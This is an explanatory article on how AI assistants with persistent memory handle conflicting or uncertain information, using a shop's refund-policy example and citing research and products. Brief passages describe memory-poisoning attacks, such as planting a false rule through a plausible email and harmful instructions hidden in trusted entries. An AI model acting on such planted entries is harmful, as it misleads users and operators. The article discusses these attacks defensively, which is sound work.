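# How AI systems can show users disagreement and uncertainty instead of settling them silently

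## What it means for an AI system to settle a conflict silently

Many AI assistants keep information from one conversation to the next. The large language model that produces an assistant's text starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so developers add a place where the system can store notes and look them up later. Eventually the notes conflict with new information, for example when a user moves house, a company changes a rule, or two documents give different figures for the same thing. The system can then show the user the disagreement and leave some of the decision to them, or it can settle the matter itself. Settling a conflict or doubt without telling the user that there was one is called *silent resolution*.

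Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers customers' questions. It has stored "refunds within 30 days" from the shop's policy page, and then it processes an email in which a manager writes "14 days". She may mean all purchases or only sale items. Twenty days after buying a coat, a customer asks whether he can still return it. If the assistant has settled the conflict silently, it gives him a fluent yes or no, and neither he nor the manager has any sign that it could just as easily have given the opposite answer.

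### The knowledge store

A *knowledge store* is whatever a system keeps outside its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) and consults later, such as memory entries about a user, files of standing instructions, or a company's knowledge base. The store can include more than users expect. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. One answer may therefore rest on both a remark the user made a year ago and an email somebody else wrote.

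Researchers define "memory" differently. In *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, Ai (2026) counts any information outside the model's current run that the system can change and later act on, including weights that developers update after release. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish external memory, such as text records and databases, from internal memory, which covers the model's weights and temporary states.

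Only external memory matters for the question of showing and approving changes, because a person can read, correct or delete an entry in a file but not a fact stored in a model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that it is hard to find where in the weights a user's birthday is stored, that methods for removing it are immature, and that each new fact takes further training. The weights do contain contradictions, but *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) had to use interpretability techniques, which read and alter a model's internal signals, to locate them. A user cannot sensibly accept or refuse a change to something that takes such specialized techniques to find.

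### Three stages at which a conflict can disappear

An AI system with a knowledge store handles information in three stages. During *writing*, the system turns a conversation or document into an entry. During *retrieval*, it searches the store for entries that are relevant to a new request and gives them to the model. During *use*, the model answers or acts on them. The system can lose a conflict at any stage, and the result looks the same from the outside whichever stage it was.

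*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes writing to memory as a choice among adding, updating, merging, superseding, quarantining and rejecting entries. It argues, reasonably, that a store which only adds entries will fill up with duplicates and stale advice. But a system can perform all six operations without telling the user. In *FadeMem* (2026), a language model compares each new entry with similar old ones. If it labels a pair contradictory, the system multiplies a value attached to the older entry by exp(−ρ × g), where g is the age gap as a share of a fixed window (at most 1) and ρ sets the strength of the suppression. With ρ at 1, for example, an entry older by the full window drops to about 37 per cent of its former value. If the model instead judges that one entry contains the other, the general entry absorbs the specific one, so a general refund rule could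 absorb an exception for sale items.

*MindMemOS* (2026) tidies its stored entries offline, in a process called dreaming. In its worked example, one entry credits the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki with *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a newer one credits him with *The Fairly OddParents*. The system archives the older entry and links the two, so that later searches return a single answer. The older entry is correct, but the benchmark behind the example rewards following the newer statement whether or not it is true, so the false entry stays active. The true one remains in the archive, where a developer could find it, but ordinary retrieval no longer returns it.

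A system can also detect a conflict without the user finding out. *Memanto* (2026) stops when a new entry contradicts an old one and asks for an explicit decision before saving it. But the request goes to the agent, the AI system doing the work, so the user learns of the conflict only if the agent passes the request on.

Products on the market also update their memory without being asked. Anthropic tells users of its assistant Claude that if they mention a deadline has moved, the next conversation will start from the new one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI's newer memory system updates entries automatically as a user's life changes, and that the user cannot see all of them. This is mostly what people want for deadlines, but the same mechanism would also handle the manager's email.

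Retrieval can hide a conflict by returning only one side of it. A search typically returns a handful of entries, so if the 30-day rule ranks third and the 14-day email ninth, the model may receive only the 30-day rule. Du notes that such failures produce no error message or log entry, only a slightly worse answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. They wrote 541 cases in which a user's records conflict with nothing in them to settle the matter, spread the records over many simulated conversations, and checked how much of each conflict reached the answering model after a memory system had processed them. Letta delivered the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases, Mem0 in 69.1, A-Mem in 47.0 and MemOS in 46.2. When only one of two competing claims got through, the model could still produce a coherent recommendation from it, with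 nothing to make a reader suspicious.

At the use stage, the model has both claims in front of it and picks one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came earlier in the text. So the order in which a search lists two entries can affect which version of the shop's refund policy the model gives.

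The stage that causes the most errors varies by system. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down cold sales pitches, and the user either accepts it or moves on. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if the user accepted, and otherwise ask. Here the system may lose a record of consent rather than one of two conflicting claims, but both pass through the same stages. Of LangMem's errors, 46 per cent arose at writing, because the stored entries no longer showed whether the user had agreed. For A-Mem, 55 per cent of errors arose at retrieval. For MemOS, 47 per cent arose at the final stage, when the model already had the evidence. Errors persisted even when the model received the complete conversation history, and 71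 per cent of those occurred although the evidence was there to read. These figures are shares of errors on one synthetic benchmark, not failure rates in daily use, but they suggest that better storage alone will not make conflicts visible.

### Kinds of conflict

A *conflict* exists when two or more pieces of information cannot all be true, or cannot all be followed, as they stand. Conflicts differ in what would settle them.

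The most familiar conflict is between new information and old. *Memanto* gives the example of a project deadline of April 15 followed by one of May 1. This is an easy case because both entries describe the same thing in nearly the same words. *STALE* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a later remark makes an old entry false without denying it. For example, the store may record that a user drives to work, and she later mentions the crowd on her morning train. An entry can also go out of date without a second statement. OpenAI gives the example of an entry about a birthday party planned for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. Ai lists how a system should decide whether a fact has expired or been contradicted as an open question.

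Two sources can also disagree while both are current. In a case from Yang and colleagues that is close to the refund example, a user asks what documents to gather for an equipment-damage claim, and the memory holds a written policy and a verbal exception to it. The records don't show whether the person who granted the exception had the authority to grant it. The two sources may also be parts of one system. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with stored memories that contradict an agent's skill files, the written procedures it follows, where neither outranks the other.

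A document may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this "context-memory conflict", where "memory" means the model's weights, not the knowledge store. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a common cause is that the facts changed after training. Only the document's side of the conflict can be inspected.

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a user contradicting the record from ordinary change. If the 30-day rule was right until Monday, it still governs a coat sold on Sunday, but if it was a misreading of the policy page, it never applied, and every summary built on it needs checking too. Records about users can also be wrong from the start. Chen and colleagues examined how two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that users never acknowledged. The agents had recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the stored proposals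 as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Last, the wording may be too ambiguous to tell whether there is a conflict. "14 days" contradicts "30 days" if the manager meant all purchases, but both rules can hold if she meant only sale items. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* warns against handling replacement, correction and coexistence with the single rule that the newest entry wins. Applied to the email, that rule would delete a policy that may still be in force.

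### Conflict, uncertainty and calibration

*Uncertainty* is doubt about a single claim, whether or not any source contradicts it. If the assistant had read the 30-day rule off a blurred scan, it might be only 60 per cent sure of the figure. More evidence about that claim, such as a sharper scan, would remove the doubt. The disagreement between the page and the email is different because each states its period clearly. To resolve it, the assistant needs to know which one governs. Averaging the two periods would not help, because nobody at the shop ever set a 22-day period.

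The two cases also call for different displays. A percentage is of some use for a doubtful claim, but for a conflict the user needs to see both claims and their *provenance*, the record of where each came from and when. Labelling the 30-day rule "60 per cent confident" would hide the email. According to Du, most current systems handle confidence levels poorly or not at all, so many could not show even the percentage.

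A displayed percentage is only useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of 100 claims made at 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be right, and if only 60 are, the system is overconfident. Yang and colleagues extend the idea to conflicts that have no single right answer, where correct claims can't be counted. They ask whether a model's expressed certainty is proportionate to the evidence, so that it commits when the evidence is clear and hedges when it is not.

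### What the shop's assistant could do

The assistant has four ways to deal with the manager's email, and each can be wrong.

| Outcome | What the store then holds | What it costs if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old rule | 14 days for everything | If she meant sale items only, the assistant refuses the coat and breaks the shop's published promise |
| Add an exception | 30 days, but 14 for sale items | If she meant everything, the shop keeps paying refunds it wanted to stop, under a rule nobody wrote |
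| Keep both | Both periods, each with its source | The customer waits while staff decide, or the model picks afresh each time and two customers get different answers |
| Ignore the email | 30 days for everything | If the change was real, the manager thinks it is in force while the assistant promises the old terms |

Some of these mistakes are noticed sooner than others. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, while one who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to. Inventing an exception is tempting because it reconciles both texts, but it may also be the hardest mistake to spot because the result reads like an ordinary policy. *Memanto* lets its agents supersede the old entry, retain it, or keep both and flag them for human review. None of these options creates an exception, which would require someone to write a sentence found in neither source.

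General rules do not settle this conflict for the assistant. Du recommends preferring the newest record, which favours the email. A shop might just as reasonably rank its published pages above internal messages, which favours the page. The manager could settle it in one line, but asking her adds friction (time, effort or interruption in her work). If such questions come all day, she may start rubber-stamping (approving changes without checking them well enough to catch the wrong ones).

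Designers and researchers have taken four positions on what the system should do:

- Ask first: the system drafts a change and puts it into force only after a person has accepted it, as in *MemoSync* (2026), a memory tool for programmers.
- Update and show: the system makes the change at once, tells the user, and lets them undo it.
- Keep both and report: the system stores the two claims with their sources and reports the disagreement when a question touches on it.
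- Decide automatically: the system settles most conflicts itself, by rule or by the model's judgement, and leaves the user undisturbed unless a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

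## First position: the system proposes a change and the user approves it

The manager wrote "14 days" but never wrote down which purchases she meant, so even a better language model could not find the answer by reading her email and the policy page more carefully. People who favour asking first therefore want the system to draft the change, show it to her, and leave the store as it is until she accepts.

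### Why the user should decide

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues for this position with an example from the design notes of a computer game. One note states that a spaceship's warp drive can exceed the speed of light. Another states that the ship moves slowly at first and then suddenly at a very high speed. The designer then adds a rule that nothing travels faster than light. The rule contradicts the first note, but the second could stay or go, depending on what the designer had in mind. The paper also cites research in which human annotators often disagreed about whether one sentence contradicted another, in many cases because it was unclear whether both sentences referred to the same thing. A program that settles such cases without asking the user has to pick one of the disputed readings.

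The other argument is that a wrong entry in a store comes back in every later session that touches on it, so it can do more damage than a wrong answer in a single conversation. The system may also write new entries that rely on the wrong one, such as a summary of the refund policy for new staff. Vaithilingam and colleagues warn that unresolved conflicts can cascade in this way as users make further changes.

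Augment Code, which makes an AI coding assistant, gives a commercial reason for asking users to approve memories in *How we built Memory Review* (2025). Its agents used to save memories that users could inspect only by opening a raw file. Poor entries piled up and users complained that they had no control, so the company added an approval step. The company is describing its own product and gives no figures, but the complaint is easy to believe.

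A user's intent settles only some conflicts. The manager can set the refund period, but her approval can't change who created a manga series or when a supplier's contract ends, and she may know less about such facts than the system does. The case for asking is therefore strongest for preferences, plans and rules, and only if the question reaches someone with the authority to set them.

### An early precedent

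Some programs left it to users to settle contradictions long before language models existed. *A Model for Belief Revision* (Martins and Shapiro, 1988) describes SNeBR, a program that drew conclusions from statements in formal logic and stored the assumptions behind each conclusion. If SNeBR derived both a statement and its negation, it combined their two sets of assumptions to list every assumption that could be at fault. Giving up any one of them would remove the known contradiction, but the logic gave no basis for choosing among them, so SNeBR left the choice to the user.

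The worked example is a puzzle in which a man called Freeman will marry the only teacher over 30 among five women. Exactly two of the women are over 30. The user guesses Ada and Cyd, but SNeBR infers from the other clues that Deb must be over 30 as well, which makes three. It reports the contradiction and gives the user three options: continue anyway, restart with different assumptions, or drop the question. When the user restarts, SNeBR goes through the two guesses and the puzzle's clues, shows how many conclusions depend on each, and asks whether to discard it, keep it or leave it undecided. The user discards both guesses and tries Bea and Deb, and SNeBR concludes that Freeman will marry Deb.

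SNeBR's user could see what else would be lost if an assumption were dropped, could put off a decision, and could keep working with the contradiction in place. Current designs don't always offer these options. But Martins and Shapiro did not think that the user should always have to choose, and they reported that work had begun on letting SNeBR revise its beliefs itself. Johnson and Shapiro's *Implementing Integrity Constraints* (2000) still describes a program that makes the user decide. By then they had also worked on an automatic mode, which assumes that the user wants consistency restored whenever a contradiction appears, whereas the user in the 1988 example could refuse to restore it.

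### From new information to an approved entry

SNeBR could list the assumptions that might be at fault because it recorded which ones each conclusion depended on. A store of ordinary sentences has no such record, so a system built on a language model has to estimate which entries a new statement affects. Suppose the shop's store contains the 30-day rule, a reply template that tells customers they have "a month to change your mind", and the opening hours.

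When the manager's email arrives, the system first searches for entries the email could affect. A search for "30 days" finds the rule but misses the template, which states the same period in different words. If the manager then approves a change to the rule alone, the two entries will conflict, and the assistant may keep promising customers a month.

Next the system labels each entry it has found as conflicting, ambiguous or unaffected. If the manager had written "14 days for everything from now on", the rule and the template would both conflict with her email. Because she wrote only "14 days", both are ambiguous, since the old period could still apply to full-price goods. The opening hours are unaffected, and the system should leave them as they are. This matters because a model that rewrites a whole document to make one change often alters unrelated lines too, as Vaithilingam and colleagues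 found while building their prototype.

The system then drafts a change and shows it beside the current entry, with the reason and the provenance of each version. For the refund rule, the manager might see this:

| | Current entry | Proposed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Refunds within 30 days | Refunds within 14 days |
| Source | The shop's policy page | Your email to staff |
| Reason for the change | | Your email gives a shorter period |
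| Still unclear | | Whether you meant all purchases or only sale items |
| Also affected | | Reply template: "a month to change your mind" |

The row about what is still unclear matters most here. Without it, the replacement would look settled, and the manager might accept it because it repeats her own number, even if she was thinking only of sale items.

She can now accept, edit, reject or defer the draft. If she edits it, she can write "30 days, but 14 for sale items". She is entitled to set that policy, whereas an assistant that wrote the same sentence by itself would be inventing one. If she rejects or defers the draft, the 30-day rule stands, but deferring leaves the question open.

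Sanity, a content-management company, has a product that handles a nearly identical case. Its *Resolve Knowledge Base issues* gives the example of a help centre that accepts returns within 30 days and a product page that lists 45 days. The software shows the two claims side by side with their sources, and the user can only keep the current entry or accept the incoming one. A manager who was referring only to sale items would find neither option right and would have to correct the policy page or the email's wording. Sanity recommends correcting the source whenever the user controls it, so that the next version of the knowledge base includes the correction.

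Last, the system records who made the decision, when, on what evidence, and what the entry looked like before. It should record rejections too, or the user will get the same question the next time the system processes the same email. Sanity saves each resolved conflict as an instruction for later builds of the knowledge base. The instruction applies until the source material changes or the user reopens the issue. If new material no longer supports an instruction, the software archives it, gives a reason, and shows it to the user, who can delete or narrow it.

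### While a proposal is waiting

Until somebody accepts the proposal, the old entry should stay in force and the new one should not affect answers. *Memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a common format for memory operations meant to work with storage tools from different makers, shows one way to guarantee this. It stores a proposed entry with a special marker in the field that normally records when somebody deleted an entry. Every search skips entries with anything in that field, so the model cannot retrieve the proposal until approval clears the marker.

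If the customer asks about his coat while the email is waiting, the assistant therefore tells him that he has 30 days. This is predictable, but if the manager did shorten the period, the shop keeps honouring the old terms until she checks her queue. The assistant also can't warn anybody about a proposal it can't see. One remedy would be to tell the model that the refund rule is under review without giving it the proposed figure. It could then pass a borderline question to staff and would have no new number to repeat by mistake.

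The store can also change while a proposal waits. If a colleague edits the rule to 21 days on Wednesday, a draft that replaces 30 with 14 no longer describes what will happen. When the manager opens the draft, the system needs to compare it with the store again. Memorywire's review page can do this because it reads the same database as the store.

The system should not treat silence as approval. A manager who hasn't answered may be on holiday, unsure, or unaware of the request. If the system applied every proposal that drew no objection within two days, the provenance record would say she had approved changes she may never have read. The personal agents that Chen and colleagues examined stored unacknowledged proposals as if users had confirmed them. Applying proposals automatically would also make it easier to plant a false rule, since an attacker would only have to send a plausible email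 and wait.

The drawback is that unanswered proposals accumulate. Sanity tells users they don't have to clear the queue before using a knowledge base, and it marks issues as critical if they affect a fact an agent is likely to state. The refund period would probably be one such fact.

Memorywire offers another way to shorten the queue. Its review page can learn from past decisions and, if the user switches this on, automatically approve a type of change after a set number of consistent answers. It still logs each automatic decision. Inferring consent from behaviour is better than inferring it from silence, but only if the earlier approvals were careful, because the software would also learn from a manager who approved changes without checking them.

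### SemanticCommit and its test with users

Vaithilingam and colleagues built a prototype called SemanticCommit to learn how people want to carry out these steps. It shows a store as a list of short entries. After typing new information, the user can check for conflicts, which colours the affected entries without changing them, or ask for changes, which also drafts rewrites. Red marks a direct conflict and pink an ambiguous one. Hovering over a flagged entry shows why the model flagged it, and the user can edit, undo or delete each change before confirming it.

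In one of their examples, an assistant's memory describes a South Korean student who has just started investing in cryptocurrency. SemanticCommit flags an entry recording that the student likes Warren Buffett's investment strategies, because Buffett has condemned cryptocurrency. The two statements have no words in common, so finding the link took general knowledge. They may not conflict, since plenty of people could admire Buffett and ignore him on this point. The student can say whether they do in their own case.

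To find affected entries, SemanticCommit first uses a language model to identify the people, things and ideas in each entry and link them in a knowledge graph. When new information arrives, it ranks the entries with a method based on PageRank, which scores items by their connections. This can retrieve an entry that relates to the new information only through another entry. The language model then classifies each retrieved entry as a direct conflict, ambiguous or not in conflict.

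The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. DropAllDocs gives the model the whole store at once and has it identify the entries that conflict. InkSync has the model write a list of text replacements, so it finds and fixes conflicts in one step. The test used 78 changes to four stores of 30 to 65 entries: two game-design documents, a set of memories about a student's finances, and a list of rules for a coding assistant.

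SemanticCommit's recall, the share of real conflicts that it flagged, was 1.6 times that of DropAllDocs and 2.2 times that of InkSync. Its precision, the share of flagged entries that were in conflict, was about the same as InkSync's, but DropAllDocs's precision was 1.6 times higher. SemanticCommit and DropAllDocs scored about the same on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. Using the graph therefore found more conflicts than giving the model everything, as DropAllDocs does, but it also raised more false alarms and did not improve detection overall.

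The researchers deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer conflicts, because people in two small pilot studies had regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false alarm as something they could skim past. That view is plausible for a person working through a list of 30 entries, but less so for a manager who gets alarms all day. The team also wrote its own test cases and ran the system on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the ratios may not hold for newer models or larger stores.

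In the main study, 12 people used both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, an OpenAI tool in which the user edits a document alongside a chat with the model. All 12 were familiar with generative AI, and ten used it daily. They worked on a game-design document and a memory about a fictional student, each with 30 entries. With each tool, they had 15 minutes to integrate three new pieces of information, one at a time.

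Six participants always checked for conflicts in SemanticCommit before changing anything, although one button did both. All but one then edited entries individually. Five other participants always started with the button that drafted changes immediately. Software engineers use the term *impact analysis* for working out what a change will affect before making it. Vaithilingam and colleagues conclude that AI tools should offer this as a separate step. Many coding assistants rewrite files first and ask for review afterwards.

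With Canvas, most participants asked the model to edit the whole document. In 18 cases, involving ten participants, Canvas did not find any conflicts. In nine of these, the participant accepted the result without further checks. In the rest, participants had to spot the problem themselves or try again with a more specific request. On eight occasions Canvas replaced or heavily rewrote the document, and the researchers told the participant to restore an earlier version.

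Five participants also trusted SemanticCommit enough to skip entries it had not flagged. An approval step can only protect users from changes and conflicts that the system shows them, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms. A detector that misses many conflicts could leave users worse off than no detector if they stop reading the entries it doesn't flag.

Participants took an average of 5 minutes 41 seconds with SemanticCommit, about 38 per cent longer than the 4 minutes 7 seconds they took with Canvas. They also did more of the work themselves, triggering an average of 4 edits one at a time, against 0.65 with Canvas. Nine of the 12 said that SemanticCommit gave them more control. Participants' ratings of their workload after each task did not differ significantly between the tools, and the researchers suggested that the added control makes up for the effort of reviewing. With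 12 people, though, a real difference in workload could easily go undetected. One participant said that the confirmations felt like overkill when there were few conflicts.

The study's most important gap is that nobody scored the finished lists for accuracy. Participants succeeded at a task by completing it in time, whether or not the entries were right. The study is therefore evidence about how people like to work, but it doesn't show that asking first produces a more accurate store. Participants also managed invented information in a short session, so the study doesn't show how they would treat the hundredth proposal about their own data. A researcher was present, and participants may have guessed which tool the researchers had built. Canvas is a general document editor, so some of its failures may come from using it for a job it wasn't made for.

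### Approving single writes or a whole new store

SemanticCommit prompts the user for a decision when it detects a conflict. Memorywire prompts a reviewer when a request to add, delete or merge entries is flagged for approval or matches a rule the operator has set. The reviewer sees how the proposed change differs from the current store, and can approve it, reject it, or combine it with an existing entry. The log records who reviewed the change and when.

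Reviewing writes rather than conflicts can catch a false entry that contradicts nothing. If the shop has no rule about receipts, a planted entry that allows refunds without one will not set off a conflict detector. Munirathinam concedes that memorywire cannot distinguish a real fact from a planted one, so a person has to check. But the approval flag is off by default, so developers get this protection only if they turn it on. Requests to expire old entries normally bypass approval, so a shop that set entries to expire after a year could lose its 30-day rule without anyone approving the change.

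Munirathinam also tested whether provenance helps repair a store after harmful entries get in. He planted 30 such entries and compared seven ways of cleaning up, scored so that doing nothing and deleting everything both earned 0. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. No automatic method could remove harmful instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources while leaving the rest of the store intact, so memorywire's recovery tool sets those entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam built both the tool and the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it gives a practical reason to record where each entry came from.

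There is no evidence yet on how people use the review page. Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 people that will mainly measure whether the page makes reviewing faster than approving everything blindly. That seems the wrong thing to measure, because blind approval is hard to beat for speed and the time a review takes does not show whether the reviewer caught a wrong entry.

In Anthropic's *Dreams*, the user approves a whole store of notes at once. The user is a developer who runs agents on Anthropic's platform, and the store holds notes the agents have built up. A dream tidies these notes by reading the existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writing a separate, reorganized store. It never modifies the original. The developer can inspect the new store and attach it to future sessions, or discard it and keep the old one. Approval is optional here too. According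 to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which launched the feature as a research preview, developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first.

Keeping the original store makes it easy to discard a bad result, but approving a whole store is much more work than approving one entry. Dreams replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, so the shop's new store would probably contain the 14-day rule. A developer could edit that entry, but would first have to notice the change among all the merged and reorganized entries. The reviewer may also have no idea what the manager meant, and the process doesn't include asking her, even though she is the one who could settle the matter.

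### A trial in doctors' offices

The most substantial evidence that people will use proposals in their ordinary work comes from medicine and predates today's language models. A patient's problem list, the part of their record that lists diagnoses and other health problems, is often incomplete or out of date. *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial in primary care of software that inferred missing problems. Clinicians in the intervention group saw an alert proposing each addition and could accept it.

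The software showed 17,043 alerts, and clinicians accepted 41.1 per cent of them. The intervention group recorded 6,277 more of the problems under study than the control group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.4. It added 70.4 per cent of its study problems through alerts, and recording improved significantly for 13 of the 17 conditions. Busy clinicians did respond to proposals, and their records became much more complete as a result.

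The acceptance rate is harder to interpret. Clinicians accepted 41.1 per cent of the alerts, so software that added every problem automatically would have recorded many that they did not accept. But the rate doesn't measure how often clinicians caught wrong proposals. Some of the remaining alerts may have been wrong, while others may have been right but reached a doctor with no time to deal with them. The proposals were also simpler than the manager's email, because they filled gaps in a record and did not require anyone to choose between two conflicting entries.

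A later study, *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023), again found that the software made problem lists more complete, but standard measures of care quality did not improve. The researchers suggest that those measures may not depend directly on what the problem list contains.

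## Second position: the system updates at once and lets the user see and undo it

Most changes to a knowledge store are routine, such as a meeting moving to Thursday or a supplier getting a new phone number. Suppose the shop's assistant makes 100 updates in a month and 95 of them are right. With an approval step, the manager has to read all 100 to stop the five wrong ones, and the 95 good ones wait until she gets to them. People who favour updating at once would have the system make every change immediately, notify her, and let her reverse the five.

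How much work this saves depends on how she finds the five errors. If she reads all 100 notices, she reads about as much as before, although no update has to wait for her. If she waits for someone to notice the errors, she saves most of the work, but the wrong entries affect customers in the meantime. Updating first therefore suits changes that are easy to undo and that do little harm before someone notices a mistake.

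### Precedents in programming and wikis

Programmers have names for the two policies, both defined in the *ASF Glossary* of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees many open-source projects. Under *review-then-commit*, a change needs colleagues' approval before it enters the shared code. Under *commit-then-review*, developers make changes at will, but a colleague can veto a change afterwards, which forces the project to reverse it. The foundation considers the second policy useful for rapid prototyping but warns that it may let more bugs through, because changes need no prior review.

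*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) examined the review policies of 25 projects. Commit-then-review, in which changes are reviewed after they go in, was the less common policy. Projects that used it reserved it for trusted developers and expected their core developers to review every change. An assistant that updates its own memory also makes changes before anyone reviews them, but the review happens only if the user reads the changes.

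A project can also switch policies as the stakes rise. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Different Development Modes* describes one project that lets developers commit code before review during normal work but requires review first as a release approaches. The shop could likewise let its assistant update phone numbers at once but ask about refund terms.

Wikis work on the same principle. An edit to most Wikipedia articles appears immediately, the article's history keeps the earlier version, and other editors can restore it. A popular article benefits from having many readers, some of whom know the subject and watch for changes. But only one person may be able to tell that the shop's refund entry is wrong, and she is busy running the shop.

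### What it takes to undo a change

The manager needs a *version history*, which keeps earlier text so that she can restore it, as well as a delete button. If the assistant replaced "30 days" with "14 days" on Monday and she only deletes the new entry, the stored policy will no longer contain any refund period, and the model may make one up. She also needs to be able to reverse one change without losing later ones. If a colleague added on Tuesday that customers must bring a receipt, restoring Sunday's version would remove that rule too.

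Provenance lets her trace the mistake. If the entry links to her email, she can quickly see how the assistant misread it and look for other entries based on the same email. As with a rejected proposal, the system has to record her decision, or it could repeat the error when it rereads the email.

None of this helps if she doesn't know anything changed. A notice that reads "Memory updated" gives her little reason to look, but "Refund period changed from 30 to 14 days for all purchases, based on your email" lets her spot the mistake without opening anything. The notice also has to reach her, not just the next customer who asks a question.

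### Withdrawing what followed from a bad entry

By the time the manager restores the 30-day rule, the system may have already acted on the 14-day one. For example, it may have written a reply template that gives customers "two weeks to change your mind" and emailed the new terms to everyone who bought something that month.

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system addressed this problem inside a reasoning program. The program records each belief's *justifications*, the other beliefs that support it, and keeps the belief as long as at least one justification holds. When it gives up a belief, it checks every belief that relied on it, drops those with no other support, and repeats the check for whatever relied on those. SNeBR, a later system, recorded the starting assumptions behind each belief instead of its immediate justifications.

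In Doyle's system, a justification can also require that some other belief is *not* held. The justification for the shop's 30-day rule could be "it is on the policy page, and nothing has replaced it". While the 14-day entry is in force, the second condition fails and the system stops using the old rule. When the manager withdraws the entry, the condition holds again and the system goes back to the old rule without anyone retyping it.

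| Effect of the 14-day entry | What withdrawal can do | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day rule went out of use | Bring the rule back | Answers the assistant has already given |
| The system wrote a reply template | Withdraw the template, or redraft it from the 30-day rule | Copies that staff have pasted into emails |
| The system emailed a notice to customers | Mark the shop's copy as wrong and list who received it | The notice in customers' inboxes, which needs a correction from the shop |
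| A customer read the notice and kept a coat he wanted to return | Nothing | His lost chance, if the 30 days run out before the correction arrives |

Withdrawal works well for the template because the system still controls it. For the notice, the system can at most help staff write to the right people, and only if there is a record that the notice depended on the 14-day entry.

Such records are harder to keep with a language model than with Doyle's program, which could record the justification for each conclusion as it drew it. A model that receives 20 entries and writes a template can't reliably report which ones it used. The system could list all 20 as justifications, but then a correction to the opening hours would cast doubt on the refund template. Flagging the template for someone to check would be safer than deleting it automatically.

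The system could also treat its own output as evidence. If it later reads the template as a source, both the email and the template will seem to support the 14-day period. When the manager withdraws the entry based on the email, the error could remain because the template still seems to support it. Doyle's system avoids this by not counting a belief as supported if that support depends on the belief itself.

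### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle memory

As of late 2026, the three best-known consumer assistants all save information without asking first. They differ in what saved information they let the user see and how thoroughly the user can remove it.

ChatGPT's newer memory system updates automatically through a background process that draws on many conversations, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. Users can read and correct a summary of the result, but OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. When a reply draws on personal context, a list called Sources may appear below it with links to the chats, memories or files involved, though this list may also be incomplete.

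Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring something up less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete it, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. Depending on the plan and platform, users may also get a version history for saved memories.

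Claude saves memory as separate topics during a chat, and the user can read, edit or delete each one in the settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* points out that correcting a firm's old name in one file corrects it in every later conversation. This is a fair argument for undo, because stored corrections carry forward just as stored errors do.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save information about sensitive topics such as health unless the user opts in. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something about one of these topics. The help page describes no such notice for ordinary topics, which would presumably include a refund policy. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, and a user who resets the whole memory cannot get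 it back.

Gemini also remembers details from past chats by default, though users can turn this off, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Google tells users who want to delete a remembered detail to delete every chat that contains it, so they have to find those chats first. In *Personal Intelligence*, Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) reported in June that Google was preparing an option for Gemini to list what it knows about a user and invite corrections.

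These systems only partly support undo. Users have a good deal of control over individual facts, but neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's describes a way to find and remove other memories that the assistant derived from a wrong one.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

The second position assumes that most automatic updates are right. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from real use. It uses chat records that 80 regular ChatGPT users obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and agreed to donate. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users, an average of about 32 each.

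To find out who had started each update, the team searched the message before it for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request, so the team classed the other 96 per cent as started by ChatGPT. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

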